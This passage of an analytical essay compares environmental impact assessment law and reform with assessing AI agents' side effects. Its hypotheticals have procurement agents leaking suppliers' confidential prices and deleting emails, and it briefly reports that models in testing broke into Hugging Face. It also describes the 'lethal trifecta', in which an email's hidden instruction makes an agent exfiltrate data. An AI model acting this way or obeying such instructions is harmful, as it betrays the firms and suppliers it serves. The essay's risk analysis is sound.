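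The revised text that the U.S. Senate considered describes NEPA as a way to study "reasonably foreseeable" effects on the human environment "of the United States". Under that wording, if an American dam flooded land in Canada, the effects there would not count.

The law also appears to limit which effects in a causal chain count. *What NEPA reform could mean for habitat review* (Waters, 2026) describes a rule in the September bill that impact statements should consider only effects with a reasonably close causal relationship to the immediate project. Agencies would leave out effects that are speculative, separate in time or place, or related to other existing or future projects. *Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment*, from Democrats on the two Senate committees behind the bill (ENR and EPW), lists no change to this rule, so it is probably now law.

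The rule may be stricter than Kavanaugh's opinion. If salt from the county's road harmed fish in a river 30 kilometres away, Kavanaugh would allow the Corps to count that harm because it comes from the road itself. The new rule, read literally, excludes it because it occurs in a separate place. A court could avoid this result by applying the words only to the effects of other projects. The 200 houses fall outside the rule under either reading.

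The law also covers fewer actions. The ENR and EPW Democrats list an exclusion for federally funded broadband in a corridor that an agency has already studied. They also say that projects funded by the Department of Transportation are exempt from review only if the federal share is below $10 million, so a $60 million highway with $9 million of federal money could qualify. The county's road would still need its wetland permit, which might still require a review even if the road qualified for an exclusion based on funding.

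*BAAJA Blast Part 2* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a think tank that supported the bill, describes new categorical exclusions for replacing the wires on existing power lines and for expanding gas pipelines within existing corridors. Agencies could also combine exclusions for a single action, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the September bill, and rely on a state, tribal or other federal review that is functionally equivalent to NEPA's. Bookbinder objects that the bill set no quality standard for state or tribal reviews.

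The 2023 amendments already set time limits for reviews. The September bill let applicants enforce deadlines in court and added unusual penalties, which Bookbinder describes. If an agency misses a deadline, senior career officials who supervise the review must spend at least half their working week on the delay, and the head of the agency may not travel more than 25 miles from the office on official business until the delay ends. The November revision kept the travel ban and clarified that it can apply to the head of the Army Corps. Earthjustice (2026), an environmental law group that opposed the bill, says the revision also appears to set a one-year deadline for federal permits that need neither an assessment nor a statement.

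The largest changes are to lawsuits.

| Rule | Before | Under the new law |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sue | Up to six years | 150 days |
| Who may sue | People whom the action harms | People who also raised the issue during the comment period and who allege direct harm |
| Temporary halt to the project | Possible for a likely NEPA violation | Not for a NEPA violation alone |
| If the review is flawed | The court could cancel the approval | The agency corrects the review while the approval stays in force |
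| Which court | Usually a district court first | The appeals court for the project's region, with exceptions |

Under the exceptions, some cases go to the appeals court in Washington, including those about agency regulations and projects under the main federal gas and electricity laws. The requirement to have commented does not apply to projects whose comment period came before the law.

The change in remedy matters most for the county. If the Corps forgot the frogs, a court could tell it to study them, but the builders could keep filling the wetland in the meantime. Bookbinder argues that agencies will put little effort into reviews that cannot endanger a project. He also thinks that another part of the law, which restricts changes to permits already issued, would prevent the Corps from acting on the corrected study. Although he opposes the law, he considers 150 days long enough for people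 who have followed a project, and he concedes that judges had already become reluctant to cancel permits because agencies usually reach the same decision after fixing the paperwork.

C2ES Action (2026), a climate advocacy group that supported the bill, commissioned a more favourable legal opinion from the law firm Arnold & Porter. The firm concludes that the law mostly preserves remedies under other statutes, and that NEPA is "likely to endure" as a meaningful part of the analysis agencies use to defend their permits. On this reading, opponents of the road could still try to stop it under the Clean Water Act, using whatever the NEPA study revealed. This would help less with harms that no other statute covers, and not at all with effects that the Corps no longer has to study.

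Supporters mainly wanted speed. The R Street Institute puts the average time for a full impact statement at 4.5 years, though the Council on Environmental Quality reported a median of 2.2 years for statements finished in 2024. Joule Post cites a Resources for the Future study in which solar and wind projects that faced lawsuits took 53 months to start operating, while the others took 38. Some of that gap may exist because people sue over the more difficult projects. Joule Post also cites a Breakthrough Institute review, which found that agencies won 71% of appeals court challenges to energy projects but that litigation still delayed the projects by 3.9 years on average. Supporters can also argue that the public gained, because the bill wrote public comment into the statute, according to the Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026).

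Major business groups, the fossil fuel and renewable energy industries, and many unions supported the law, according to Geman's *Trump signs landmark energy permitting bill into law* (2026). Many large environmental groups lobbied against it, and most House and Senate Democrats voted no. Seventeen state attorneys general also raised legal objections. In its *Guide to the Impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), Earthjustice welcomes the bill's electricity grid reforms but objects that the bill puts fast development ahead of public health and the environment.

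### Harm by deployers and users

An AI developer could borrow the reasoning of *Public Citizen* to argue that it need not assess what other people do with its agent:

1. Nobody is responsible for assessing harm that they have no power to prevent.
2. A developer has no power to prevent what deployers and users do.
3. A developer is therefore not responsible for assessing it.

The premise that an actor is not responsible for effects it has no power to prevent fits a government agency better than a company. The truck safety agency lacked that power because a statute required it to register every qualified carrier. No such statute requires a developer to sell its agent to every firm that asks, so the developer can turn a customer away, delay the release or sell a version that drafts emails but cannot send them.

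Studying a harm also does not mean accepting blame for it, any more than a hydrologist accepts blame for the farm drains by including them in a forecast. Even if a developer could not stop its agent from forwarding confidential emails, it could tell 5,000 firms how often this happens, and each firm could then restrict the agent. In the trucking case, however, the Court assumed that the study would be useful only to the agency writing it.

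If each party studies only what it fully controls, an effect can go unstudied, as the truck exhaust did. The developer did not choose the furniture maker's permissions and the furniture maker did not train the model, so neither would study what happens when this model has access to this mailbox.

The premise is right that a developer should not have to predict every purchase at every firm, especially if nobody could act on the prediction. That is a reason to limit the study to effects that somebody can prevent.

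Whether developers lack power depends on how they release a model. Customers use many models over the internet, on servers the developer controls. Other developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone with suitable computers can run a copy.

| Stage | Model on the developer's servers | Model with public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | The developer can retrain it, limit it or hold it back | The same |
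| During use | The developer can monitor requests, block some actions and close accounts | The developer usually cannot see or stop what people do with their copies |
| After someone discovers a harm | The developer can change or withdraw the model for all customers | The developer can publish a better version, but old copies remain |
| Removing safeguards | Customers can change the model only in ways the developer allows | Skilled users can retrain the model to remove them |

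A developer that runs a model on its own servers is mostly wrong to claim that it is powerless, though its control has limits. It may have promised not to read some customers' data, and automated monitors miss things. It can also see the agent delete an email without knowing that the email was the firm's only copy of an invoice.

A developer that publishes its model's weights largely loses control over how the model is used, but it made the choice to publish. The oil company in *Finch* also lost control of its oil after selling it, and the court looked at the earlier choice to extract. Because publication is so hard to undo, the developer has more reason to study likely uses beforehand, including uses by people who remove the safeguards. There are still good reasons to publish weights. For example, the furniture maker could run the agent on its own computers and keep its suppliers' letters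 in-house.

A better defence for developers relies on foreseeability. In *Finch*, Leggatt contrasted oil with steel. Almost all oil ends up as fuel, whereas steel can become a bridge, a saucepan or a car, so a steelworks need not assess how people use all the products made from its steel. A general-purpose model is like steel in this respect. A procurement agent is closer to oil, since nearly every customer will use it to contact suppliers and place orders. Even a developer that has never heard of the furniture maker can predict that the agent will handle confidential prices.

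### A supplier loses a contract

Suppose a small varnish maker offers a furniture maker a confidential discounted price of $18 a litre. The furniture maker asks its agent to find a better deal. The agent forwards the quotation to a rival supplier, which offers $17.50 and wins the order, worth $30,000 a year. Two months later, the rival uses what it learned from the quotation to take another of the varnish maker's customers, a door factory that spends $90,000 a year. Revealing the quotation was a side effect of the agent's task, which was to find cheaper varnish.

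Under the but-for test, the agent caused only the losses that would not have happened without it. If the rival had already planned to offer $17.50, the varnish maker would have lost the furniture order anyway, so the agent did not cause that $30,000 loss. The agent did cause the $90,000 loss of the door factory's business, because the rival would not otherwise have known how low to bid.

The choice of baseline could hide even that. The agent would look like an improvement over an employee who used to reveal prices more often, but a varnish maker would still be worse off if the agent revealed a price that the employee would have kept secret.

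The developer could have foreseen the leak, since tests such as OpenAI's simulated workplaces already check for data going where it should not. If the agent reveals prices four times a year at each of 5,000 firms, it causes 20,000 leaks a year. The developer could not have named the varnish maker, but it could have expected thousands of suppliers to be in the same position, and it could easily have foreseen that a rival would use the prices. The door factory was much harder for both the developer and the furniture maker to foresee.

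Several parties pass the power test. The furniture maker could have required an employee to approve any email that passes one supplier's documents to another. A developer running the agent on its own servers could have required that approval by default, or blocked such emails. A developer that released the weights publicly could have trained the agent beforehand to keep quotations private, but could not have stopped a customer from undoing that training. The rival could have ignored the quotation. Each party's power counts even when others had it too, so the developer cannot drop the leak from its assessment just because the furniture maker could also have prevented it.

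The court cases differ mainly over what followed the leak. Under Kavanaugh's reasoning, the rival's bid to the door factory would probably count as a separate decision, outside the developer's assessment. Even *Finch* might not require the developer to include the bid, because a rival is only likely to use a leaked price, whereas people were practically certain to burn the oil. Under either approach, the developer would still have to study the leak, because it is the agent's own action. The developer can measure how often the agent sends one supplier's prices to another without forecasting who buys varnish from whom. The furniture maker can add what the developer doesn't know, such as which suppliers sent their prices in confidence.

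## Cumulative effects and the splitting of projects

A supplier can also suffer harm that no single agent causes. If a varnish maker's staff spend three minutes answering one procurement agent's request for a price, requests from thousands of agents may leave them time for little else. Assessors find such cumulative effects hard to study because each assessment usually covers only one project.

Under the 1978 US definition, given in the Council on Environmental Quality's *Terminology and Index* (2010), a cumulative effect can come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions" over a period of time. It does not matter who takes the actions other than the project being assessed.

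An indirect effect, such as houses built beside the county's road, results from one project through a longer chain of causes, whereas a cumulative effect arises when several activities affect the same thing. Project splitting means dividing one project into parts so that each looks too small to need full review. The county would be doing this if it applied for its six-kilometre road as three separate two-kilometre roads.

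Splitting a project hides the cumulative effect of its parts, and *Environmental impact assessment of projects* (2022), a guide to EU court rulings, covers splitting and cumulative effects under one heading. But cumulative effects also arise when every proponent is honest and none knows what the others are planning.

The 1978 regulations are no longer in force, and the December 2026 law probably lets American agencies leave out effects tied to other projects. EU authorities must still consider such effects at screening.

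### Salt in a pond

The Council on Environmental Quality published a non-binding handbook in 1997, *Considering Cumulative Effects Under NEPA*, which breaks the work into eleven steps. The core of the method is five tasks:

1. Choose what to protect. The assessor starts from the frogs in a pond and asks what threatens them, whereas an ordinary assessment starts from the road and asks what it does.
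2. Set limits in space and time. For salt, the right area is all the land that drains into the pond, and the right period is long enough for salt to build up.
3. List the other activities that affect the pond, including past ones that still matter and future ones that somebody can reasonably foresee.
4. Estimate the combined load.
5. Compare the load with what the frogs can bear.

Suppose the county's road would add salt to a pond that already receives salt from older roads, and a company plans to build a warehouse with a large car park nearby. To protect freshwater life, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recommends keeping the long-term concentration of chloride, the main harmful part of road salt, below 230 milligrams per litre.

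| Source | Chloride (milligrams per litre) |
|---|---|
| Natural level | 20 |
| Existing roads | 90 |
| The county's new road | 60 |
| The warehouse car park | 80 |
| Total | 250 |

The pond is at 110 today. The county can truthfully report that its road alone would raise the level only to 170, and the warehouse company can truthfully report that its car park alone would raise it to 190. Each of these levels is safely below the limit, but if both projects go ahead, the pond will exceed it.

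Effects can also interact, as the EPA noted in 1999 in guidance for its reviewers. If the embankment dries out a third of the pond in August, the same amount of salt is left in less water, and its concentration reaches 375 milligrams per litre.

The area the assessor chooses can decide the result. The rise in salt almost disappears if the assessor averages it over all 60 ponds in the county, and an area that stops at the edge of the road leaves out the warehouse. No single boundary suits every resource, so guidance from Caltrans, California's transport department, allows for different cumulative impacts on different resources. The ecologist might need one map for salt, a larger one for the places frogs migrate from, and none for carbon dioxide, which affects the climate wherever it is emitted.

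### Why this part of an assessment is so often weak

Canada has required federal assessments to cover cumulative effects since 1995. In *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada* (2006), Duinker and Greig concluded that the practice was "in dire straits". They traced the failure to six problems. One is that a project assessment is the wrong place to assess cumulative effects, because its purpose is to get one project approved, not to keep a river or a caribou herd healthy. Two others are that few people know how much damage an ecosystem can take and that assessors handle future developments badly. The Canadian act covered projects that "have been or will be carried out". A narrow reading of those words excludes a warehouse whose owner has not yet applied for a permit.

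Two years later, *Refocusing Cumulative Effects Assessment* (Greig, 2008) still called performance "hugely disappointing". It quoted Bill Ross, a Canadian assessment specialist, who said that thinking people are concerned about "the cumulative effects of everything" rather than those of a particular project. *Looking Up, Down, and Sideways* (Sinclair, Doelle and Duinker, 2016) found little improvement after 25 years of attention. It reported that some practitioners treat cumulative effects as an irritant and assess them only because the law requires it.

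Duinker and Greig wrote several of these works between them, so the criticisms are not fully independent, and the critics relied heavily on their own experience. Singh and colleagues found a median of zero significant cumulative effects, which gives the critics some independent support.

Much of the problem comes from the proponent's position, so better training would not solve it. The county may not know about the warehouse, has no right to measure salt on other people's land, and cannot order anyone else to use less. Dubé makes a similar point about Canadian industry in *Assessing Cumulative Effects of Canadian Waters*, writing that assessments by companies seeking approval failed to track and predict how change was accumulating relative to limits.

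Even with perfect data, somebody must decide which project gives way. The pond can take another 120 milligrams per litre. The county's road would add 60 and the warehouse 80, so whichever is built first leaves too little capacity for the other. Adding up the effects doesn't show which project the district needs more.

Proponents often avoid this question by reporting their project's share of the total. The road would add 60 of the pond's final 250 milligrams, or 24%. If other roads had already brought the pond to 420 milligrams, the same 60 would be only 12.5% of the total. By this measure, a project therefore looks least harmful where people have already done the most damage.

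In *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021), a court in the province considered the combined effects of projects that were usually approved one permit at a time. Over decades, British Columbia had approved oil and gas wells, roads and logging in the territory of the Blueberry River First Nations. By 2018, about 85% of the area lay within 250 metres of an industrial disturbance. The judge found that the province had no adequate way to account for cumulative effects and had broken its treaty promise to protect hunting, fishing and trapping. In 2023 the province and the First Nations agreed to cap new disturbance from oil and gas at 750 hectares a year. Assessors can measure each later project against a cap of this kind.

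### A timber road in Idaho

American courts have dealt more successfully with splitting. In the early 1980s the US Forest Service wanted to build a road into a roadless part of a national forest in Idaho so that companies could cut timber there. It assessed the road on its own, found no significant impact, and then assessed timber sales separately. Landowners, ranchers and conservation groups sued.

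In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), Judge Sneed ruled that the Forest Service had to study a road and related timber sales in one impact statement. According to Hapke (1985), this was the first appeals court ruling to interpret the 1978 rules on connected actions. Those rules treated actions as connected if one automatically triggers another that may need an impact statement, if one cannot proceed without the other, or if both are interdependent parts of a larger action that justifies them. The road and the sales were connected because the sales could not happen without the road, and the Forest Service would not have built the road without the sales.

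The order of decisions also mattered. Suppose a road costs $3 million and the timber is worth $2 million after the cost of cutting it. An official who considers them together sees a loss of $1 million, plus damage to a river. Once the road is built, its cost can't be recovered, so the sales look like a gain of $2 million. The court recognised that building the road would tip the balance towards selling the timber, even if an official who weighed both at the start would have refused. The summary in Environmental Law Reporter (1988) describes a later case in which the Forest Service awarded contracts to rebuild a road before preparing the assessments. The court again held that the road and the timber sales belonged in a single study.

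Courts often ask whether each part of a project has "independent utility", meaning that it would go ahead without the other. In a case described by the law firm Perkins Coie, a wind farm on private land was to use an access road across federal land. The wind farm would have gone ahead without that road, because the company could have built one over private land instead. The federal agency therefore did not have to study the wind farm along with the road. A magistrate reached the opposite result about a military training range and the wing of about 70 aircraft that would use it, because nobody would have proposed the range without the aircraft (Environmental Law Reporter, 1994).

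The test is sensible, but it depends on what would have happened otherwise, which the proponent knows best. A county could say that each two-kilometre piece of its road serves a few farms and is useful in itself. The 1978 regulations had a second safeguard against this, which barred anyone from avoiding a finding of significance by breaking an action "down into small component parts".

### Irish bogs and the limits of a threshold

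Neither safeguard does much about many small projects with different owners. The EU's highest court dealt with that problem in *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999). Ireland's size thresholds ignored sensitive locations and also let large numbers of projects escape assessment.

| Activity | Irish threshold | What happened below it |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting peat | 50 hectares | No peat project had ever had an assessment, although machines had greatly increased extraction |
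| New forest | 70 hectares, counting the applicant's adjacent planting in the previous three years | Different owners could plant side by side without an assessment |
| Clearing land for farming | 100 hectares | A survey found 59 new sites, 256 hectares in all, in the Burren, an area of rare limestone pavement |

The cleared sites in the Burren averaged little more than four hectares, so each was far below the threshold. Ireland argued that the total was insignificant compared with the Burren's 30,000 hectares, and that the European Commission, which brought the case, had not proved that anyone had abused the thresholds.

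The court did not require proof of abuse, because the defect was in the wording of the Irish rules. A country may exempt a class of small projects only if all the exempt projects together are unlikely to have significant effects. It must also stop developers from getting around the law by splitting projects.

Ireland reasonably worried that an assessment would cost a family more than the turf it cut for its own fire was worth. The court allowed for this by suggesting several thresholds that vary with the nature and location of the project. A low threshold could then apply to machine cutting on rare bogs without covering households that cut their own turf. The Commission lost on sheep farming because it showed that the farming had grown without restraint but not that it counted as a "project" under the directive. A large cumulative effect therefore stayed outside the law.

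### Studying the whole region once

If no single proponent can assess the combined effects of many projects, a public authority can do so in a programme-level assessment. For the pond, the county and state could map every source of salt, set a limit for each pond and decide how much new development that limit allows. The road and the warehouse would then each need only a short study of whether they fit within the limit. EU law has required environmental assessments of many public plans and programmes since 2004.

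An agency has to assess a programme only once somebody has proposed it. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), environmental groups wanted a single impact statement for coal mining across the Northern Great Plains. The US Supreme Court refused to require one because the government had no plan for the region as a whole. The Court accepted that an agency must consider proposals together if they are pending at the same time and would have a combined effect on a region. Projects proposed one after another can therefore avoid a joint study.

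American solar power illustrates both the benefits and the drawbacks of regional studies. In 2008 the federal government began a single study of large solar plants on public land in six south-western states, and in 2012 it designated 17 zones for them. When companies applied to build in one of the Nevada zones, officials finished the project reviews in about ten months, which they said was less than half the usual time. But the regional study had taken four years, and most possible sites were outside the zones. Solar technology and demand then changed so much that the government did another study and, in late 2024, replaced the plan with one covering eleven states.

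A programme study can also spread errors. If the hydrologist underestimates the salt from car parks by half, every project that relies on the study will use the wrong figure. American law limits reliance on such studies to five years, which gives some protection, but five years is far too long for AI models that developers replace every few months.

### Five thousand furniture makers

Suppose the furniture maker's agent sends 40 enquiries a day, spread over 1,000 suppliers. Each supplier receives about one every 25 days, which averages out to about seven seconds of staff time a day. No assessor would call this significant. If 5,000 firms use the agent in the same way, each supplier receives 200 enquiries a day and needs ten hours of staff time to answer them.

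The five tasks apply fairly directly here. The resource to protect is the suppliers' time. The assessment covers the group of suppliers that these firms share, over a period long enough to include busy seasons. The other activities to count include enquiries from people and from rival developers' agents. If a typical supplier has one employee who can spend four hours a day on quotations, it can answer 80 enquiries a day, and the combined load reaches that number when about 2,000 firms have switched on the agent.

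The extra enquiries bring the suppliers no extra business. Suppose each firm makes one purchase a day and, before using the agent, had an employee ask four suppliers for prices. Each supplier then answered 20 enquiries a day and won five orders. With the agent, each supplier answers 200 and still wins five, so it prepares 40 quotations for each sale instead of four. The firms may get lower prices for a while, but suppliers will eventually have to charge for the work or stop answering. They could also pay for agents to write the replies and save their employees' time, but a small varnish maker may have good reasons not to let a machine set its prices.

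If a regulator set a threshold modelled on the Irish rules and exempted every firm whose agent sent fewer than 100 enquiries a day, all 5,000 firms would be exempt and none of this would be assessed.

### Crawlers and bug reports

Public websites already carry a combined load from many bots. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that its bandwidth use for image and video downloads had grown by 50% since January 2024. It attributed the increase largely to bots that collect material for AI models. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the traffic that used the most resources. People tend to read popular pages, which Wikimedia stores on servers near them. Crawlers also fetch obscure pages, which have to come from its main data centres.

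Crawlers are usually simple programs, not AI agents, so the case shows only how such a load builds up. Wikimedia pays to serve all the requests, but each operator sees only its own.

Machine-written bug reports take up people's time more directly. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free program that many devices use to transfer data. In July 2025 he wrote that about a fifth of that year's security reports were worthless AI text and that only about 5% of all reports had identified a real vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four of the roughly seven people on curl's security team for half an hour to three hours. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for security reports, mainly to remove the incentive to send bad ones.

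Most people who send such reports send only a few, so an assessment of one user's agent would find almost no effect. Better agents will not necessarily reduce the load. In autumn 2025, a researcher using AI tools sent curl a long list of suspected faults, which led to about 50 fixes. Stenberg welcomed the list, but somebody still had to read and check every item. An assessment would have to count that work as well as the benefit of the fixes.

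### Copies that fail together

Enquiries from many agents add up. Copies of one model also share its weaknesses, so they can make the same mistake at the same time. Environmental assessors rarely have to consider this, because two roads are unlikely to fail at the same time for the same reason. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, includes correlated failure among the dangers of systems with many agents.

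Suppose each of the 5,000 agents has a 1% chance on any day of ordering twice as much varnish as its firm needs. If the mistakes are independent, about 50 firms over-order each day, rarely more than 75, and suppliers would hardly notice. Suppose instead that every copy makes the mistake when it encounters a certain date format, which appears one day in 100. Then all 5,000 firms double their orders on that day, and none do on the other 99. The average is still 50 a day, so a test that reports only the average error rate cannot distinguish the two cases, and system cards mostly report only that average.

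Buying agents from several developers would make them less likely to fail together, though perhaps by less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The figure could be quite different for agents making purchases. A developer could measure it by giving many copies of an agent the same unusual email and counting how many fail together.

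### Updates, new tools and internal use

A developer that changes its model every few weeks could in principle divide one large change into many small ones. Ordinary updates would not count as splitting under the independent utility test, because the developer would sell each version whether or not the next one followed. Even so, the changes can accumulate. If each of ten updates makes unrequested deletions 10% more common, the final rate is about 2.6 times the original. But if each system card compares the model only with its predecessor, the baseline shifts with every update and each card shows only a 10% rise.

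The Irish forestry rule was a partial remedy because it counted an applicant's adjacent planting over three years as one area. Some AI rules work similarly. California's SB 53 counts the computing power used for later training and modifications together with that of the original training run, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by training in stages. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024, which the company has since rewritten, called for a new full assessment once a model's effective computing power had grown fourfold or six months of further training and similar improvements had accumulated. For side effects, a developer could compare each version with a fixed older one and repeat the full set of tests whenever the total change passes a published limit. Repeating them for every small update would cost much more and delay security fixes.

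Adding tools one at a time is closer to true splitting. Suppose the furniture maker first lets the agent read suppliers' emails, then gives it the firm's confidential price files, and a month later lets it send emails without approval. Each step looks minor, but together they let a dishonest supplier hide an instruction in an email that makes the agent send back the confidential prices. In June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison called this combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out the "lethal trifecta". Because the danger comes from the combination, a firm that reviews each permission separately will miss it. If the firm planned all three steps from the start, then under the logic of *Thomas* it must review them together before taking the first. If it did not, it should still review the whole set each time it adds a tool.

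Internal use before release raises the same problem as the timber road. By the time a developer writes the system card, its engineers may have relied on the model for months, and the company may have promised it to customers. Refusing the release would then mean giving up much of what the company has already built. Internal use would probably pass the independent utility test, since a developer would want the model for its own work even if it never sold it. Internal use therefore needs its own assessment before it starts. Models can also harm outsiders before release, as when models still being tested broke into Hugging Face in 2026. SB 53 partly meets this need by requiring large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but the requirement does not cover smaller harms.

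### Who could hold the shared data

Somebody would have to count the enquiries from all firms to know that a supplier receives 200 a day, and the furniture maker cannot do this because it sees only its own 40.

A developer that runs the agent on its own servers could quickly and cheaply count the messages to each supplier without reading them, but it would not see those sent by its rivals' agents. If three developers each had 5,000 customers, every supplier would receive 600 enquiries a day, and each developer would see only 200 of them. Developers that publish their models' weights would see almost none of the enquiries their models send. The count would also show who buys from whom, which customers may not want their developer to analyse.

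Suppliers can see the total load they receive, as Wikimedia did, but they can't tell where it comes from, since an agent's email can look exactly like an employee's. Some developers have begun to attach digital signatures to their agents' web requests so that websites can recognise them. If emails carried a similar signature, a supplier could tell agents from people and one developer's agents from another's. Somebody would still need to collect the figures from small suppliers.

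A regulator could compel every developer to report, could keep the figures confidential, and would have the power to act on them. But it would have to decide in advance what developers must count, so it would probably learn of a new kind of load only after suppliers complained.

A common register would be a compromise between these options. Since the late 1980s, American factories have reported their yearly releases of listed toxic chemicals to a public inventory, so anyone can add up what reaches a given river. Developers could report how many messages, orders and web requests their agents send to each industry, using totals broad enough to conceal individual customers. The American inventory exempts facilities that handle less than set amounts, so it misses some of the small sources that matter most in a cumulative study. A register for agents could avoid this gap by collecting totals from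 developers rather than from 5,000 firms.

Counting alone would not reduce the load. If agents by default asked only five suppliers about each purchase, each supplier in the example would receive 25 enquiries a day instead of 200. No firm has much reason to accept that limit alone, since it would give up the chance of a lower price while its competitors went on asking 40. A single developer might lose customers by imposing it. Rival developers that agreed to impose it could break competition law by limiting how hard their customers can bargain. A regulator could set the limit lawfully, but it would first have to decide how much of the suppliers' time is worth using to make varnish slightly cheaper.

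## Who writes the assessment and who pays for it

A county that wants to build a road normally also pays for the study of the road's environmental effects. It hires a consulting firm, whose ecologist counts the frogs at the site and drafts the assessment. If the draft predicts serious harm, the county may lose its permit, and it may hire a different firm for the next study.

The choice of firm can distort an assessment even if nobody lies. Suppose ten honest ecologists would predict losses of between 15% and 50% of the frogs, with a middle estimate of a third. If the county hires a firm whose estimates usually come out low, the firm may honestly predict a loss of only 20%.

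There are still good reasons for the arrangement. The county's engineers know the design best, and they can move the embankment as soon as the ecologist warns them about it. The county also pays for the study, rather than taxpayers elsewhere. Giving the job to a public agency does not always remove the conflict of interest, since the US Forest Service wanted its timber road in Idaho as much as any company would have.

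### Rules on who may write it

Under the 1978 US regulations, a federal agency had to prepare a full impact statement itself or choose the contractor who did. The contractor had to declare that it had no financial interest in the outcome, although the project's sponsor usually paid for the work. In 2023 Congress required each lead agency to have procedures that let a sponsor prepare its own environmental assessment or impact statement under the agency's supervision. The agency must evaluate the document independently and remains responsible for it.

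The law of December 2026 probably keeps this arrangement, since the ENR and EPW Democrats list no change to it among the late revisions. But they say a state or tribal agency can now lead a review if it is already reviewing the project under authority granted by federal law. A state that badly wants the county's road could then supervise the county's statement.

Supervision also takes staff. If one hydrologist at the Corps oversees forty statements a year, she has about six working days for each. In that time she can spot a missing chapter but can hardly rebuild a water model.

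Sponsors can also pay the agency. ENR's *Senate Committee Advances Budget With Fast-Tracked NEPA Option* describes a June 2025 proposal to let project owners buy a faster review. The next month, Congress passed a version under which a sponsor pays 125% of the expected cost of a full statement and the agency must finish it within a year. The sponsor gets this deadline whatever the statement concludes, so the agency has less reason to please the sponsor than a paid consultant does. But a one-year deadline may limit field surveys, such as frog counts, to a single breeding season.

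In the EU, the proponent prepares the report. Since 2014 it has had to use "competent experts", and a public authority that assesses its own project must separate the officials who propose the project from those who decide whether to approve it.

### Playing down an effect without a false sentence

A consultant who wants to please the client can usually do so without writing anything untrue, for example by defining the project's purpose so that only one option fits. The city of Marion, Illinois, wanted to dam a creek for a reservoir to supply itself and a neighbouring water district. The Corps accepted that the purpose was to supply both from a single source, so its study never properly considered using separate sources. In *Simmons v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (1997), an appeals court rejected the study because the Corps had not shown why one source had to serve both.

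Some reformers want to give sponsors more control over the statement of purpose. The SPEED Act, an earlier House bill, would have made the statement reflect the sponsor's goals. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, says this would stop agencies from rewriting proposals into smaller or different projects. That would fairly protect a company whose wind farm an agency wanted to shrink until it lost money. But it would also let the county insist on "a direct road to the hospital" and rule out the second ambulance station.

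A small study area can also hide an effect. The assessment of the Xayaburi dam in Laos covered the Mekong only to ten kilometres downstream. The river continues through Cambodia and Vietnam, where millions of people depend on its fish.

A short assessment period works in the same way. In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency set a radiation standard for a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, that applied for 10,000 years. The National Academy of Sciences had advised the agency to cover the time of greatest risk, which could come much later, and in 2004 an appeals court struck down the 10,000-year limit. The regulator chose that limit, so a short period is not always the proponent's choice.

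Vague wording protects an author because nobody can later prove it wrong. In 1998 an appeals court considered a Forest Service study of a timber sale at Cuddy Mountain, Idaho. The court held that general statements about "possible" effects and "some risk" were not enough unless the agency explained why it could not be more definite.

Finally, an author can assume that whatever nobody measured is absent. For a planned molybdenum mine at Mount Hope, Nevada, the Bureau of Land Management assumed that the existing air contained none of several pollutants. This lowers the predicted total for each pollutant, making it more likely to stay within the legal limit. An appeals court rejected the assumption in 2016 because the agency had not justified it.

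The new American law may make omissions easier. *The Managers' Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (Bookbinder, 2026) quotes a provision under which agencies need not consider research that becomes public after they announce a review. If a university published a frog survey a month after the Corps announced its study of the road, the Corps could ignore it. Bookbinder sees no reason for the rule except to limit bad news about a project. Without a cut-off, though, new papers could keep a review open for years. A date near the end of the comment period would prevent that while excluding less research.

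### Pressure, copying and invention

Don Driscoll and colleagues (2021), in *Consequences of information suppression in ecological and conservation sciences*, surveyed about 220 Australian ecologists and conservation scientists. Of those in industry, including consultants, 30% said their employers had unduly interfered with what they communicated, compared with 34% in government and 5% in universities. People who have experienced interference may be more likely to answer such a survey, so the true rates could be lower. Still, the government figure is another reason to doubt that moving assessments into a government agency would be enough to prevent interference.

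Some authors cheat outright. A 2020 assessment of dredging in Shenzhen Bay, in southern China, named Zhanjiang, a port city hundreds of kilometres away, 35 times. The authorities fined both the research institute that wrote it and the city transport bureau that commissioned it. In India, campaigners found that the assessment of a bauxite mine in Ratnagiri, on the tropical west coast, had copied passages from a study of a Russian mine, including a description of spruce and birch forests. These authors were careless as well as dishonest, and someone who copied a wildlife count from a neighbouring district and changed the place names would be much harder to catch.

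Reusing old work can also be legitimate. The ENR and EPW Democrats say that under the new US law an agency may use existing federal analysis from "a different but similar project". A study of how fast culverts silt up could serve several wetland roads, if somebody checks that the wetlands are alike.

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on how to make outside checkers more honest comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit, for which a certified firm visits three times to sample air and water. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480). A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost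 about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors probably did not take all the samples.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that were subject to this kind of audit, most of them textile factories. A random draw put 233 plants under a new system for two years, 2009 and 2010, and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

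1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
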